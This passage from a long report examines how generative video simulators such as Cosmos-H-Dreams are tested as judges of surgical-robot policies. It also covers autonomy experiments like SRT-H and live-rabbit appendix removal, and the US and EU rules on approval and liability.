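The best evidence that a video simulator can judge surgical policies comes from an earlier model, Cosmos-Surg-dVRK, which covers only the dVRK-Si. Across four suturing tasks, success rates in its videos correlated with success rates on the real robot at 0.76, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none.

Zbinden and colleagues trained the model on about 13 hours of SutureBot-style recordings, including failures. They then tested three general policies, π0, GR00T N1 and GR00T N1.5, each in a half-trained and a fully trained version. On the real robot, each of the six versions made ten attempts at each of four tasks, 240 in all: picking up the needle, handing it over, driving it through the pad and tying a knot.

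Each simulated attempt began with the first image from a real attempt. The policy chose its movements based on that image, the simulator generated the next 12 frames, and the policy responded to the last of them. The researchers ran each attempt three times with different random numbers, which produced 720 videos.

Zbinden and colleagues assessed the videos with a second model, based on Meta's V-JEPA 2 video model. They trained it on 2,310 hand-labelled clips to detect success and physically impossible events, such as a gripper passing through an object. An attempt counted as a success only if the task was finished before anything impossible happened. The model's labels matched those of human raters about as closely as two human raters' labels matched each other.

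The correlation is encouraging, especially since the real success rates are imprecise. A policy that succeeds half the time will get three to seven successes in most sets of ten attempts, so even a perfect simulator would not reach a correlation of 1. But the simulator overestimated success rates by 15 percentage points on average. In some of its videos, a needle jumped into a gripper that was not lined up with it.

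This bias was much larger when Zbinden and colleagues trained the simulator only on successes. When people judged the videos, its success rates were 32.5 points too high, compared with 14 points for the version also trained on failures. That version also had more training data, which could explain part of the improvement, but the gap is large and fits the expected effect of leaving out failures. The researchers report that success-only training lowered performance on all tasks and measures, but for knot tying, the correlation with real results was higher without failures (0.92) than with them (0.84).

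A constant bias matters little to a developer who only wants to know which policy is better. To measure ranking errors, Zbinden and colleagues used the gap in real performance between policies that the simulator put in the wrong order. If policy A beats policy B by 30 percentage points on the robot but loses to it in the simulator, the error is 0.30. The largest such error for each policy, averaged across policies, was 0.10. The simulator can therefore help weed out weak policies, but it is less useful for choosing between two that are nearly equal.

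Zbinden and colleagues also tried the method on pig gallbladders, using a policy that clipped and cut a duct. The policy succeeded in seven of nine attempts on the real robot and eight of nine in a separately trained simulator. Nine attempts are too few to show that the method works on tissue, particularly since a simulator that always predicted success would have shown nine successes, only two more than the real robot achieved.

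In the Open-H paper, Nelson and colleagues report no comparable test of the multi-robot Cosmos-H simulator but list one as a next step. They used a different simulator, Cosmos-Surg-dVRK, to screen versions of GR00T-H.

### From two days to 40 minutes

According to SurgRob's *Surgical robotics beyond NVIDIA GTC* (2026), developers can run 600 tests in 40 minutes in simulation, compared with two days on a physical robot. Neither the Open-H paper nor the Cosmos-Surg-dVRK study reports these figures, so their origin is unclear.

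Two days for 600 tests is plausible. Two eight-hour working days would allow 1.6 minutes per test, and the real attempts in the Cosmos-Surg-dVRK study could last up to a minute before someone reset the robot.

Finishing 600 tests in 40 minutes would require about 15 copies of the simulator running in parallel on many processors, or much shorter tests. The standard Cosmos-H simulator generates about ten frames a second, so a one-minute test takes about a minute, and one copy would need ten hours for all 600. A laboratory can rent more processors far more easily than it can acquire more surgical robots, so the claimed advantage may well be real.

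The comparison leaves out the preparation. Before running their first simulated test, Zbinden and colleagues had to collect the recordings, train the simulator on 32 processors and label clips for the model that judged the results. A new task or robot would require repeating at least some of this work. This preparation makes more sense for a team that will test dozens of versions of a policy than for one that will test two.

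### Cosmos-H-Dreams and live control

Ten frames a second is too slow for a person to steer the simulated instruments comfortably. On 27 July 2026, Nvidia released Cosmos-H-Dreams, which generates about 160 frames a second on a single workstation processor. Each second of simulated surgery needs only ten frames, so the simulator can run 600 one-minute tests in about 38 minutes, not counting the time the policies need to choose their movements.

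The speed comes mainly from *distillation*, in which a slow model, the teacher, trains a faster one, the student. In *NVIDIA Cosmos-H-Dreams*, Gamazo Tejero, Zbinden and colleagues (2026) made the teacher by fine-tuning the Cosmos-H simulator on dVRK suturing, including failed attempts such as dropped needles, needles that missed the pad and knots that did not hold. They first trained the teacher to predict 12 frames at a time, then gradually increased this to 72, which worked better than training on long clips from the start.

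The teacher is slow because it refines random numbers in 35 steps. It also processes all the frames of a clip together, so later frames can influence earlier ones. This is impossible in live use because the operator has not made the later movements yet. The student takes two or four steps and uses only the current movements and earlier frames. It stores information from recent frames and can keep the first image as a fixed reference, which gives it more information than the single frame the original simulator carries forward.

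The student first learns to copy the teacher's stored results. If training ended there, the student would have a problem much like that of policies trained on demonstrations, because it would have been trained to continue from clean images but in use has to continue from its own. If it drew the needle slightly too thick in one block of frames, the next block would start from that error and might make it worse.

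*Self-forcing* addresses this by having the student generate long sequences during training from its own earlier frames, including their faults. The training compares the general character of these videos with that of real ones. Comparing each frame with a real recording would be of limited use, because a generated sequence can reasonably develop differently.

Two other networks provide this comparison. Each receives a copy of the student's clip with noise added. One, which stays fixed, estimates how to change the clip to make it more like real video. The other learns during training what the student's videos usually look like, and estimates how to change the clip to make it more like those. If x̂ is the student's clip and s_real and s_student are the two estimates, the student learns to move its output towards:

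x̂ − (s_student − s_real)

If the student usually draws suture thread too thick, the two estimates differ around the thread, and the target has a thinner thread. If the student's videos already look real, the estimates match and the target is the clip itself.

Distillation reduced the quality of the video. On 12 test recordings, the average pixel error rose by only about 9%, from 0.051 for the teacher to 0.056 for the fastest student, but a measure designed to reflect how different two images look to people rose by 40%. Most of that loss appeared in the four-step student, so cutting the steps from four to two added little to it. The most visible faults were in the thread, which could change shape where it folded or crossed over itself.

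These faults matter when the simulator judges policies. Gamazo Tejero and colleagues repeated the earlier test with the same types of policy and tasks.

| Comparison with the real robot | Cosmos-Surg-dVRK | Cosmos-H-Dreams |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, needle pick-up | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Correlation, handover | 0.66 | −0.39 |
| Correlation, needle through pad | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Correlation, knot tying | 0.73 | −0.24 |
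| Correlation, all tasks together | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Average error in success rate | 15 points too high | 12 points too low |
| Average ranking error | 0.10 | 0.23 |

For handover and knot tying, the policies that did better in Cosmos-H-Dreams tended to do worse on the robot. Each task has only six points of comparison, so these negative correlations could easily be due to chance, but they provide no evidence that the simulator can predict robot performance on these tasks. Even the correlation of 0.77 for driving the needle through the pad is uncertain (p ≈ 0.07).

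The overall figure of 0.70 doesn't show this problem. If every policy is better at picking up needles than at tying knots, a simulator can produce a good overall correlation just by reproducing that difference, even if it ranks the policies badly within each task. Developers usually want to compare policies on the same task, so the figures for each task are more useful to them. Gamazo Tejero and colleagues conclude that Cosmos-H-Dreams cannot yet replace the slower simulator for testing fine work with two instruments.

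Developers can also use simulators to generate training data. In the process described in Isaac for Healthcare's *Surgical Robotic Generative Physics Simulator*, a person controls a robot, the Cosmos-H simulator generates video from the movements, and software varies the video's appearance. The movements are therefore already known, whereas *Cosmos-H-Surgical* estimates them from finished video. But the generated video has to follow the movements accurately. If it shows the gripper 3 millimetres from where the movements put it, a policy will learn to miss by that distance. Gamazo Tejero and colleagues leave for future work whether training on episodes from Cosmos-H-Dreams helps a policy on a real robot.

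### CMR's console and the October release

A person can control Cosmos-H-Dreams with a keyboard, a virtual-reality headset or a surgeon's console. Nvidia (2026) worked with CMR Surgical and the engineering company Cambridge Consultants to connect the model to the console controls of Versius. Software translates the operator's hand movements, the opening of the jaws, and the energy and thumbstick signals into the 44-number format. The model then generates the view that an endoscope would normally provide, so the operator can practise without a robot or tissue.

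CMR included this technology in its July demonstrations of the Versius Plus. According to Nvidia, CMR and Cambridge Consultants are also using Cosmos-H-Dreams to generate simulations for individual patients. A simulation that starts with an image from a patient's operation can reproduce how the anatomy looks, but one image cannot show how stiff the tissue is or where a vessel runs beneath the surface. The model would have to infer those details from other patients' data.

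The version of Cosmos-H-Dreams that Nvidia released in July simulates only suturing on a dVRK pad. Its successor, Cosmos3-H-Dreams, released on 20 October, simulates gallbladder removal with the Versius. Nvidia trained it on recordings of real operations in which the left instrument is a grasper and the right is a hook that cuts with electric current.

许's *英伟达推出临床手术AI模拟器，基于真实手术录像训练而成* is the most detailed account of the release. The new simulator is much larger than the first and produces a sharper picture.

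| | Cosmos-H-Dreams | Cosmos3-H-Dreams |
|---|---|---|
| Release | July 2026 | October 2026 |
| Scene | Suturing on a pad | Gallbladder removal in patients |
| Robot | dVRK | Versius |
| Parameters in the starting model | 2 billion | 16 billion |
| Picture size | 512 × 288 | 832 × 480 |
| Control values per movement | 20, padded to 44 | 28 |

The 28 values cover the position and orientation of both instruments, their jaws, the electric current and the thumbsticks. Nvidia first trained the 16-billion-parameter model on Open-H, then used distillation and self-forcing to make it fast enough for live control on one processor. Developers can choose between two separately trained versions, one that refines each block of video in four steps and a faster one that uses two.

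Longer simulations are also more difficult because the model stores more information about earlier frames. Cosmos3-H-Dreams compresses that history with a component called FadeMem.

In Nvidia's demonstration, two videos started from the same image of an operation and developed differently because the operator had moved the instruments differently. This check matters because a model could produce convincing surgical video while largely ignoring the controls. It does not show that either video is accurate. Nvidia describes the simulator as a research tool and lists tests of tissue mechanics and evaluation by surgeons among the remaining work.

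The gallbladder recordings may also contain too few failures, like the rest of Open-H. For suturing, the researchers could deliberately drop needles and miss the pad, but a surgeon cannot deliberately cut the wrong duct in a patient, so the model will have seen few examples of the mistakes that matter most. Recordings from animal tissue or artificial models could fill part of this gap, though these would look and behave differently from human tissue.

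### Computing the physics instead

Nvidia's Medical Physics Simulation framework, released five days before Cosmos-H-Dreams, combines conventional calculations of contact, friction and motion with video from Cosmos-H-Dreams. Developers can use the calculations and the video for different jobs.

The framework's main example is steering a catheter and guidewire through blood vessels. Software calculates how the flexible instruments bend against the vessel walls and produces the X-ray image a doctor would use to follow them. A policy learns through reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error in which each attempt receives a score.

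Reinforcement learning can take an enormous number of attempts, so speed is essential. Nvidia reports that running 8,192 simulated environments in parallel cut the computing time for training on one benchmark from more than five hours to under two minutes. That time excludes building the simulation and checking that the policy works on a real device, so the headline of The Next Web's *Nvidia’s open-source simulator trains surgical robots in under two minutes* (2026) makes the result sound broader than it is.

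Computed physics also suits trial-and-error learning because the simulator has the exact position of the catheter, so it can score every attempt without a second model to interpret a video. A policy that learns this way will also exploit any simulator mistake that earns a high score. For example, if a video simulator shows the needle rising whenever the jaws close nearby, the policy could learn to close them in the wrong place.

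In a technical post about the framework, Nvidia contrasts the "deterministic physical guarantees" of conventional calculations with the visual variety of generated video. A deterministic simulation always gives the same result for the same starting point and movements, which makes a failure easier to reproduce and investigate. The result can still be wrong if a programmer enters the wrong stiffness for an artery. Engineers can directly measure the properties of well-understood materials such as a metal guidewire, but living tissue is harder to measure because it varies between patients and changes when a surgeon cuts or heats it.

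The framework also has a module that calculates how soft tissue deforms and sends the resulting forces to the user's hand more than 30 times a second. The Cosmos-H models cannot learn to do this from Open-H, which has no measurements of the force between surgical instruments and tissue. A trainee could therefore use them to practise how a movement looks, but not how hard to pull.

A newer approach combines the two methods in a single simulation. In November 2026, Nvidia released four general-purpose simulation models based on Cosmos 3. *Cosmos 3 splits physics simulation from rendering* (O'Shei, 2026) describes one that turns contacts and distances calculated by conventional software into realistic camera images. Another predicts the images directly from a robot's controls, as the Cosmos-H simulators do. O'Shei considers the combined method far more reliable for testing policies, because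 small physical errors in predicted video accumulate, but gives no supporting measurements.

For suturing, a combined simulator could calculate the positions of the needle, thread and grippers while the model draws wet tissue and reflections. That would address the worst faults in Cosmos-H-Dreams, which involve thin objects touching or crossing. It would help less with gallbladder removal, where the simulator would also have to calculate how the tissue stretches, tears and bleeds.

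## What separates these models from use on patients

Nelson and colleagues tested GR00T-H only on artificial models and on tissue outside the body, and they write that animal studies must come before any use on people. The remaining work depends on what the model is for. A simulator for trainee surgeons never touches a patient, but a robot that removed a gallbladder by itself would have to handle every complication of the operation.

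### Four possible uses

Training surgeons is probably the nearest use. CMR Surgical, Cambridge Consultants and Nvidia are already connecting the Versius console to a Cosmos-H simulator for this purpose. Open-H supplies video of real operations and, for the Versius, records of the surgeon's hand movements.

*Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026) shows how a training programme could use those records. A veterinarian practised in a simulator for 18 minutes, then used an experimental console to dissect a pig's gallbladder. The researchers compared the veterinarian's grip and use of the workspace with Open-H's Versius recordings of 99 gallbladder operations, which average about 48 minutes of video per operation.

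A learner could get the same comparison after every practice session. But an unusual grip isn't necessarily a bad one, and Open-H has no data on patient outcomes to show which habits matter. Developers would also need to make the simulated tissue resist realistically, and to show in a trial that people who practise on the simulator operate better afterwards.

Software that gives advice during an operation also leaves the surgeon in control. Medtronic's Touch Surgery Aide already does this in a simple way, and Proximie is developing models for a similar purpose. *SurgOnAir* (2026) presents software that narrates surgical video in real time. Open-H offers developers of such software 489 hours of Versius operations, with labels for about 205 of them. The labels describe what surgeons did but not whether it was the right choice, which software would need to learn to give good advice. Developers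 would also need recordings of mistakes and complications, and evidence that the software's warnings help surgeons more than they distract them.

GR00T-H is best suited to automating a single step under a surgeon's supervision. Open-H has the matched images and movements needed to train a model for this, particularly for suturing. Axel Krieger's laboratory at Johns Hopkins is pursuing this use. In a November 2025 interview with Medical Design Briefs, Krieger described a robot that would suture, clip or cut while the surgeon supervised and made the larger decisions. *Supervised Autonomous Bimanual Suction and Cauterization for Bleeding Control* (2026) applies the idea to bleeding. One instrument sucks away blood while another seals the wound. The researchers tested the pair on a spleen outside the body with fluid pumped through it.

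Other researchers would first automate the work of a surgeon's assistant. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a 2026 review, recommends starting with moving the camera and holding tissue aside, because automating these jobs relieves surgeons of routine work without replacing their judgement. Wang and colleagues make a similar case for following a suture thread. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes a test on artificial models in which the same surgeon works with an autonomous assistant and with human assistants of three skill levels. Open-H is of little help with assistants' tasks because most of its recordings of them are simulated.

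Performing a whole operation is much further off, though some of Krieger's team have said it is their goal, according to The Robot Report. Open-H covers four common operations, but mostly in one-minute clips. A robot working alone would also have to identify the patient's anatomy, choose the order of the steps, deal with bleeding and recognise when to abandon the plan.

### SRT-H and the live-animal experiments

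Krieger's group produced the best-known evidence for surgical autonomy with the Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT-H). *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the robot completed one part of a gallbladder removal, clipping the duct and artery and cutting between the clips, on all eight pig gallbladders tested, with no human help. None of the eight appeared in the training data.

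SRT-H consists of two policies. The upper policy takes in the video and outputs an instruction for the current task, a correction such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a flag that selects either the instruction or the correction. The lower policy turns the selected sentence into movements. In one test, the clip applier was about to close around both tubes, but the upper policy switched to a correction in time. GR00T-H has no such upper policy.

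According to the project's website, *SRT-H* (2025), the training set contains about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 gallbladders. In some demonstrations, the operator deliberately missed a grasp or misaligned the grippers and then showed how to recover. The demonstrations are probably the recordings Johns Hopkins later released as ImitateCholec, most of which are now in Open-H.

SRT-H's eight successes in eight operations leave a lot of doubt about its reliability, because a system with a 69% success rate would have about a 5% chance of the same result. To rule out a failure rate of 1% with the same confidence, the researchers would need about 300 operations without a failure. The tissue also came from a butcher, so it did not bleed or move with breathing, although SRT-H still worked when the researchers added red dye to imitate blood. SRT-H took longer than a human surgeon, according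 to Fierce Biotech's *Johns Hopkins’ AI-powered, voice-controlled robot performs autonomous surgery*.

Robots have acted autonomously in living animals too. In 2022 an older Krieger robot, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), operated on a live pig. Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder* calls this the first autonomous robotic surgery on a live animal. STAR joined sections of bowel by following an engineered plan and tracking markers on the tissue. In 2025 Long and colleagues trained policies in a simulator, and those policies then pulled tissue aside, picked up gauze and placed clips in a live animal.

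The most advanced result from 2026 is an appendix removal in live rabbits. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) attached small sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded a little over two hours of demonstrations, 849 in total, on four rabbits. They trained a policy on the recordings and ran it on four other rabbits, using two general-purpose robot arms. In three of the four, the policy grasped and lifted the appendix, brought up the second instrument and cut with electric current. These three procedures took between 15 and 34 seconds each.

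In the fourth rabbit, a safety check on the arm's joints stopped the robot before the policy could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. In the successful operations, the surgeon also placed the instruments and pressed a key to tell the policy which phase came next. Yee and colleagues had built software to recognise the phase from video, but on video from the endoscope they used in the live operations, it agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time.

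| | SRT-H | Rabbit experiment | GR00T-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue | Pig gallbladders outside the body | Living rabbits | Pork belly |
| Work done by the policy | Clipping and cutting | Grasping, lifting and cutting the appendix | 29 suturing steps, each attempted separately |
| Choice of the next step | Software | Surgeon | Outside the model |
| Result | 8 of 8 | 3 of 4 | 64% of attempts at single steps |

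The first two experiments suggest that a policy trained for one short procedure can work on animals it has not seen. Neither used a general model, though Yee and colleagues fine-tuned GR00T-H for comparison on 74 minutes of recordings from rabbit cadavers and tested it in a physics simulator. GR00T-H got as far as lifting the appendix in half of 16 attempts but never completed the approach, which ends with the jaws closed on tissue. The small policy they eventually chose completed it in 81% of its attempts.

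The comparison put GR00T-H at a disadvantage because the robot arms differed from nearly all those in its surgical training, the organs were simulated, and the small policy received the correct phase while GR00T-H did not. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that 601 hours of surgical training will give a model an advantage on every new robot and operation.

*In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) describes two gallbladder removals on live pigs, performed with humanoid robots that a senior surgeon controlled from a console. The experiment was widely reported in July 2026, but it provides no evidence about autonomy. The American College of Surgeons described the surgery as teleoperated in the title of its report, *Fellows Participate in First Teleoperated Humanoid Robot Surgery* (2026).

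### What GR00T-H cannot detect

Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that GR00T-H has no way to detect or respond to torn tissue, a failed instrument or a patient who moves. It outputs only movements, so it cannot raise an alarm or hand control back to the surgeon. A new camera image may change its next plan, but the model can respond usefully to an emergency only if its training recordings contained something similar, and Open-H has very few labelled failures.

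Tearing is hard to detect because tissue can be under dangerous tension before anything changes in the image. Force sensors would help, and they are reaching the market. *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Intuitive announced European clearance for force feedback on its da Vinci 5. But Open-H has no recordings with force readings from surgical instruments, so a developer would have to collect new ones before a policy could learn to use the sensors.

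GR00T-H also works without the robot's own position readings, so it could detect a jammed joint only from the image. A fault of this kind occurred in the pig experiment with the veterinarian, when the software on the patient's side stalled for 3.7 minutes and needed a restart. A person can stop and wait during a stall, but a policy might keep sending movement commands based on a frozen image.

Breathing causes trouble even for simpler software. *Supervised Autonomous Bimanual Suction and Cauterization for Bleeding Control* points out that one earlier method of finding blood relied on the assumption that only fluid and instruments move in the picture, but everything moves when a patient breathes.

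The last gap is that errors accumulate, which helps explain why GR00T-H failed to finish most of its sutures on silicone. A supervising surgeon could repair small errors between steps, which is a good reason to automate one step at a time. But supervision is less effective when the robot moves fast. Yee and colleagues capped their robot arms at 50 millimetres a second. At that speed, an instrument would travel 25 millimetres before a surgeon with a reaction time of half a second could stop it.

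Developers can put conventional safety checks around a learned policy. In the rabbit experiment, the electric current came on only if five conditions held, including closed jaws on the cutting instrument and an operator's switch. The robot would also have stopped if an instrument strayed more than 5 millimetres from its line through the entry point, and the largest error was 0.84 millimetres. Such checks can prevent a burn from open jaws or a tear at the incision, but they would not prevent a robot from cutting the wrong duct.

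The same experiment shows why a developer cannot establish safety from recordings alone. As Yee and colleagues let more of the vision network adapt to their data, the average error in predicting recorded movements fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of simulated attempts in which an instrument pushed dangerously against its entry point rose from 6% to 69%.

### Why animal studies come next

Living tissue varies in stiffness, bleeds and moves. Nelson and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how GR00T-H would perform on it. In an animal study, researchers can test a model under all these conditions at once without putting a patient at risk, then watch the animal for harm that the camera didn't show, such as a slow leak or a burn. All four rabbits survived the week of observation after their operations, with no visible abnormalities.

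Training on dead tissue may be a poor substitute for training on live tissue. Yee and colleagues compared policies trained first on rabbit cadavers and then on live rabbits with policies trained only on live rabbits. The cadaver training reduced average error from 1.41 to 1.22 when only a quarter of the live recordings were available, but made almost no difference with half or more.

Open-H has almost no dVRK recordings from living bodies, so a team testing GR00T-H on a live pig with that robot would probably have to record new demonstrations first.

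In the United States, a company that wants to try a high-risk device on patients normally needs an investigational device exemption from the FDA, and the application must include results from earlier laboratory and animal tests. Krieger described the same sequence for SRT-H, with tests in live animals and then permission for a first study in humans. Animal tests don't fully reproduce the conditions surgeons find in patients, because most laboratory pigs are young and healthy, while a patient's gallbladder may be inflamed and stuck to its surroundings by scar tissue.

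### Approval, later changes and liability

The United States and the European Union regulate surgical robots that act on their own under the ordinary rules for medical devices, which get stricter as the risk increases. Neither has a separate approval route for these robots.

Most surgical robots in the United States have reached the market through the FDA's 510(k) process, which requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A company cannot use this process if its technology raises different questions of safety and effectiveness, as a robot that chooses its own movements probably would. It could then apply for De Novo classification, which is for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk, or for premarket approval, the most demanding route. The AquaBeam, which *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* describes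 as the first FDA-cleared robot to remove tissue autonomously, went through De Novo. But the AquaBeam follows a plan that the surgeon has drawn on an image of the prostate, so the FDA could review the plan and the machine's accuracy separately, whereas GR00T-H has no plan to review.

In the EU, a company must show an independent organisation called a notified body that its device meets the Medical Device Regulation. Rule 22 assigns the highest risk class to treatment devices with a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines how they manage the patient. A robot that interpreted the video and decided where to cut might fall under this rule, and its maker would then normally have to run a clinical investigation. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is due to add further duties for such devices, including designing them so that the people in charge can understand their limits, override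 them and stop them.

Changes after approval matter for a model like GR00T-H, which needs fine-tuning for each task and perhaps again as its robot wears. American law lets a company submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its original application, describing the intended changes, how it will make and test them, and their likely effects. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application.

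A robot maker could, for example, plan to retrain one robot's output layer on 200 new demonstrations and install the result only if it passed a fixed set of tests. It probably could not use the plan to add a new kind of operation, because the device has to stay within its intended use. The AI Act similarly allows for changes the company specified in advance, but under the Medical Device Regulation, a significant change can still require another review by the notified body.

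Liability for an error depends on its cause. A court could hold the surgeon responsible for careless supervision, the hospital for poor training or maintenance, or the manufacturer for a defective product. In the United States, the manufacturer's liability also depends on how the device was approved. The Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that premarket approval, the strictest review, blocks many state-law claims against a device's manufacturer. Because 510(k) clearance generally doesn't block these claims, a patient injured by a robot with premarket approval could find it harder to sue the company that made it.

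The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly covers software, including AI. An injured patient does not have to prove negligence, and a court can presume a product was defective if the technology makes the defect excessively difficult to prove. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product is still liable for that product. A robot maker that used GR00T-H would therefore be the obvious company to sue, even if the fault lay in Nvidia's training or in a mislabelled recording.

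### How soon supervised automation might arrive

Krieger expects surgical autonomy to develop as it did in cars, where cruise control and lane keeping came long before cars without steering wheels. *SRT-H*'s lead author, Ji Woong Kim, says the work shows that AI models can be reliable enough for surgical autonomy. Jeffrey Jopling, a surgeon on the team, favours automating an operation one part at a time.

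Mathias Unberath, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins, also proposes starting with supervised automation. At a health technology conference in Las Vegas in November 2026, he presented a robot performing part of a gallbladder operation on a live pig, according to Health Data Management's *Johns Hopkins tests surgical robots in simulated operating rooms* (2026). He also showed a humanoid robot clearing bottles from a mock operating room. His team had tried many versions of the task in a digital replica of the room, then run a selected version on the real robot.

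Unberath's main point was that a machine that chooses its own movements has to be tested on the whole range of anatomy, situations and rooms it might encounter, whereas a hospital can judge one that follows a fixed plan largely by how precisely it repeats the plan. This is a strong argument for starting with one step of an operation, since the range is much smaller for placing a clip than for removing a gallbladder. Progress should still be expected to be slow, because even one step would need far more than eight trials.

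Krieger and Unberath founded Semaphor Surgical with Tito Porras, a former neurosurgery resident, to bring autonomy into operating rooms. According to Future Nexus, they concluded while developing the software that the market was not ready for it. Krieger and Unberath, who is still the company's chief technology officer, have a commercial interest in the field as well as direct experience of its difficulties.

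Sceptics object to the goal as well as the timetable. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* cites a growing number of experts, including Battaglia and colleagues, who consider it clinically inappropriate and strategically mistaken to treat autonomy as progress towards replacing the surgeon. Krieger says that he does not want to replace surgeons either, but he and the sceptics still differ over whether a robot should take over the surgeon's tasks, such as suturing, or whether developers should concentrate on understanding and supporting what the surgeon is trying to do.

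The evidence so far favours starting with tasks such as holding a camera or pulling tissue gently aside, where the surgeon has time to notice and correct a mistake. A cut can't be undone, and cutting was also GR00T-H's weakest skill on pork belly. In the rabbit experiment, a learned policy did make a cut in a living animal, but the surgeon chose when, and the policy was built for that one operation.
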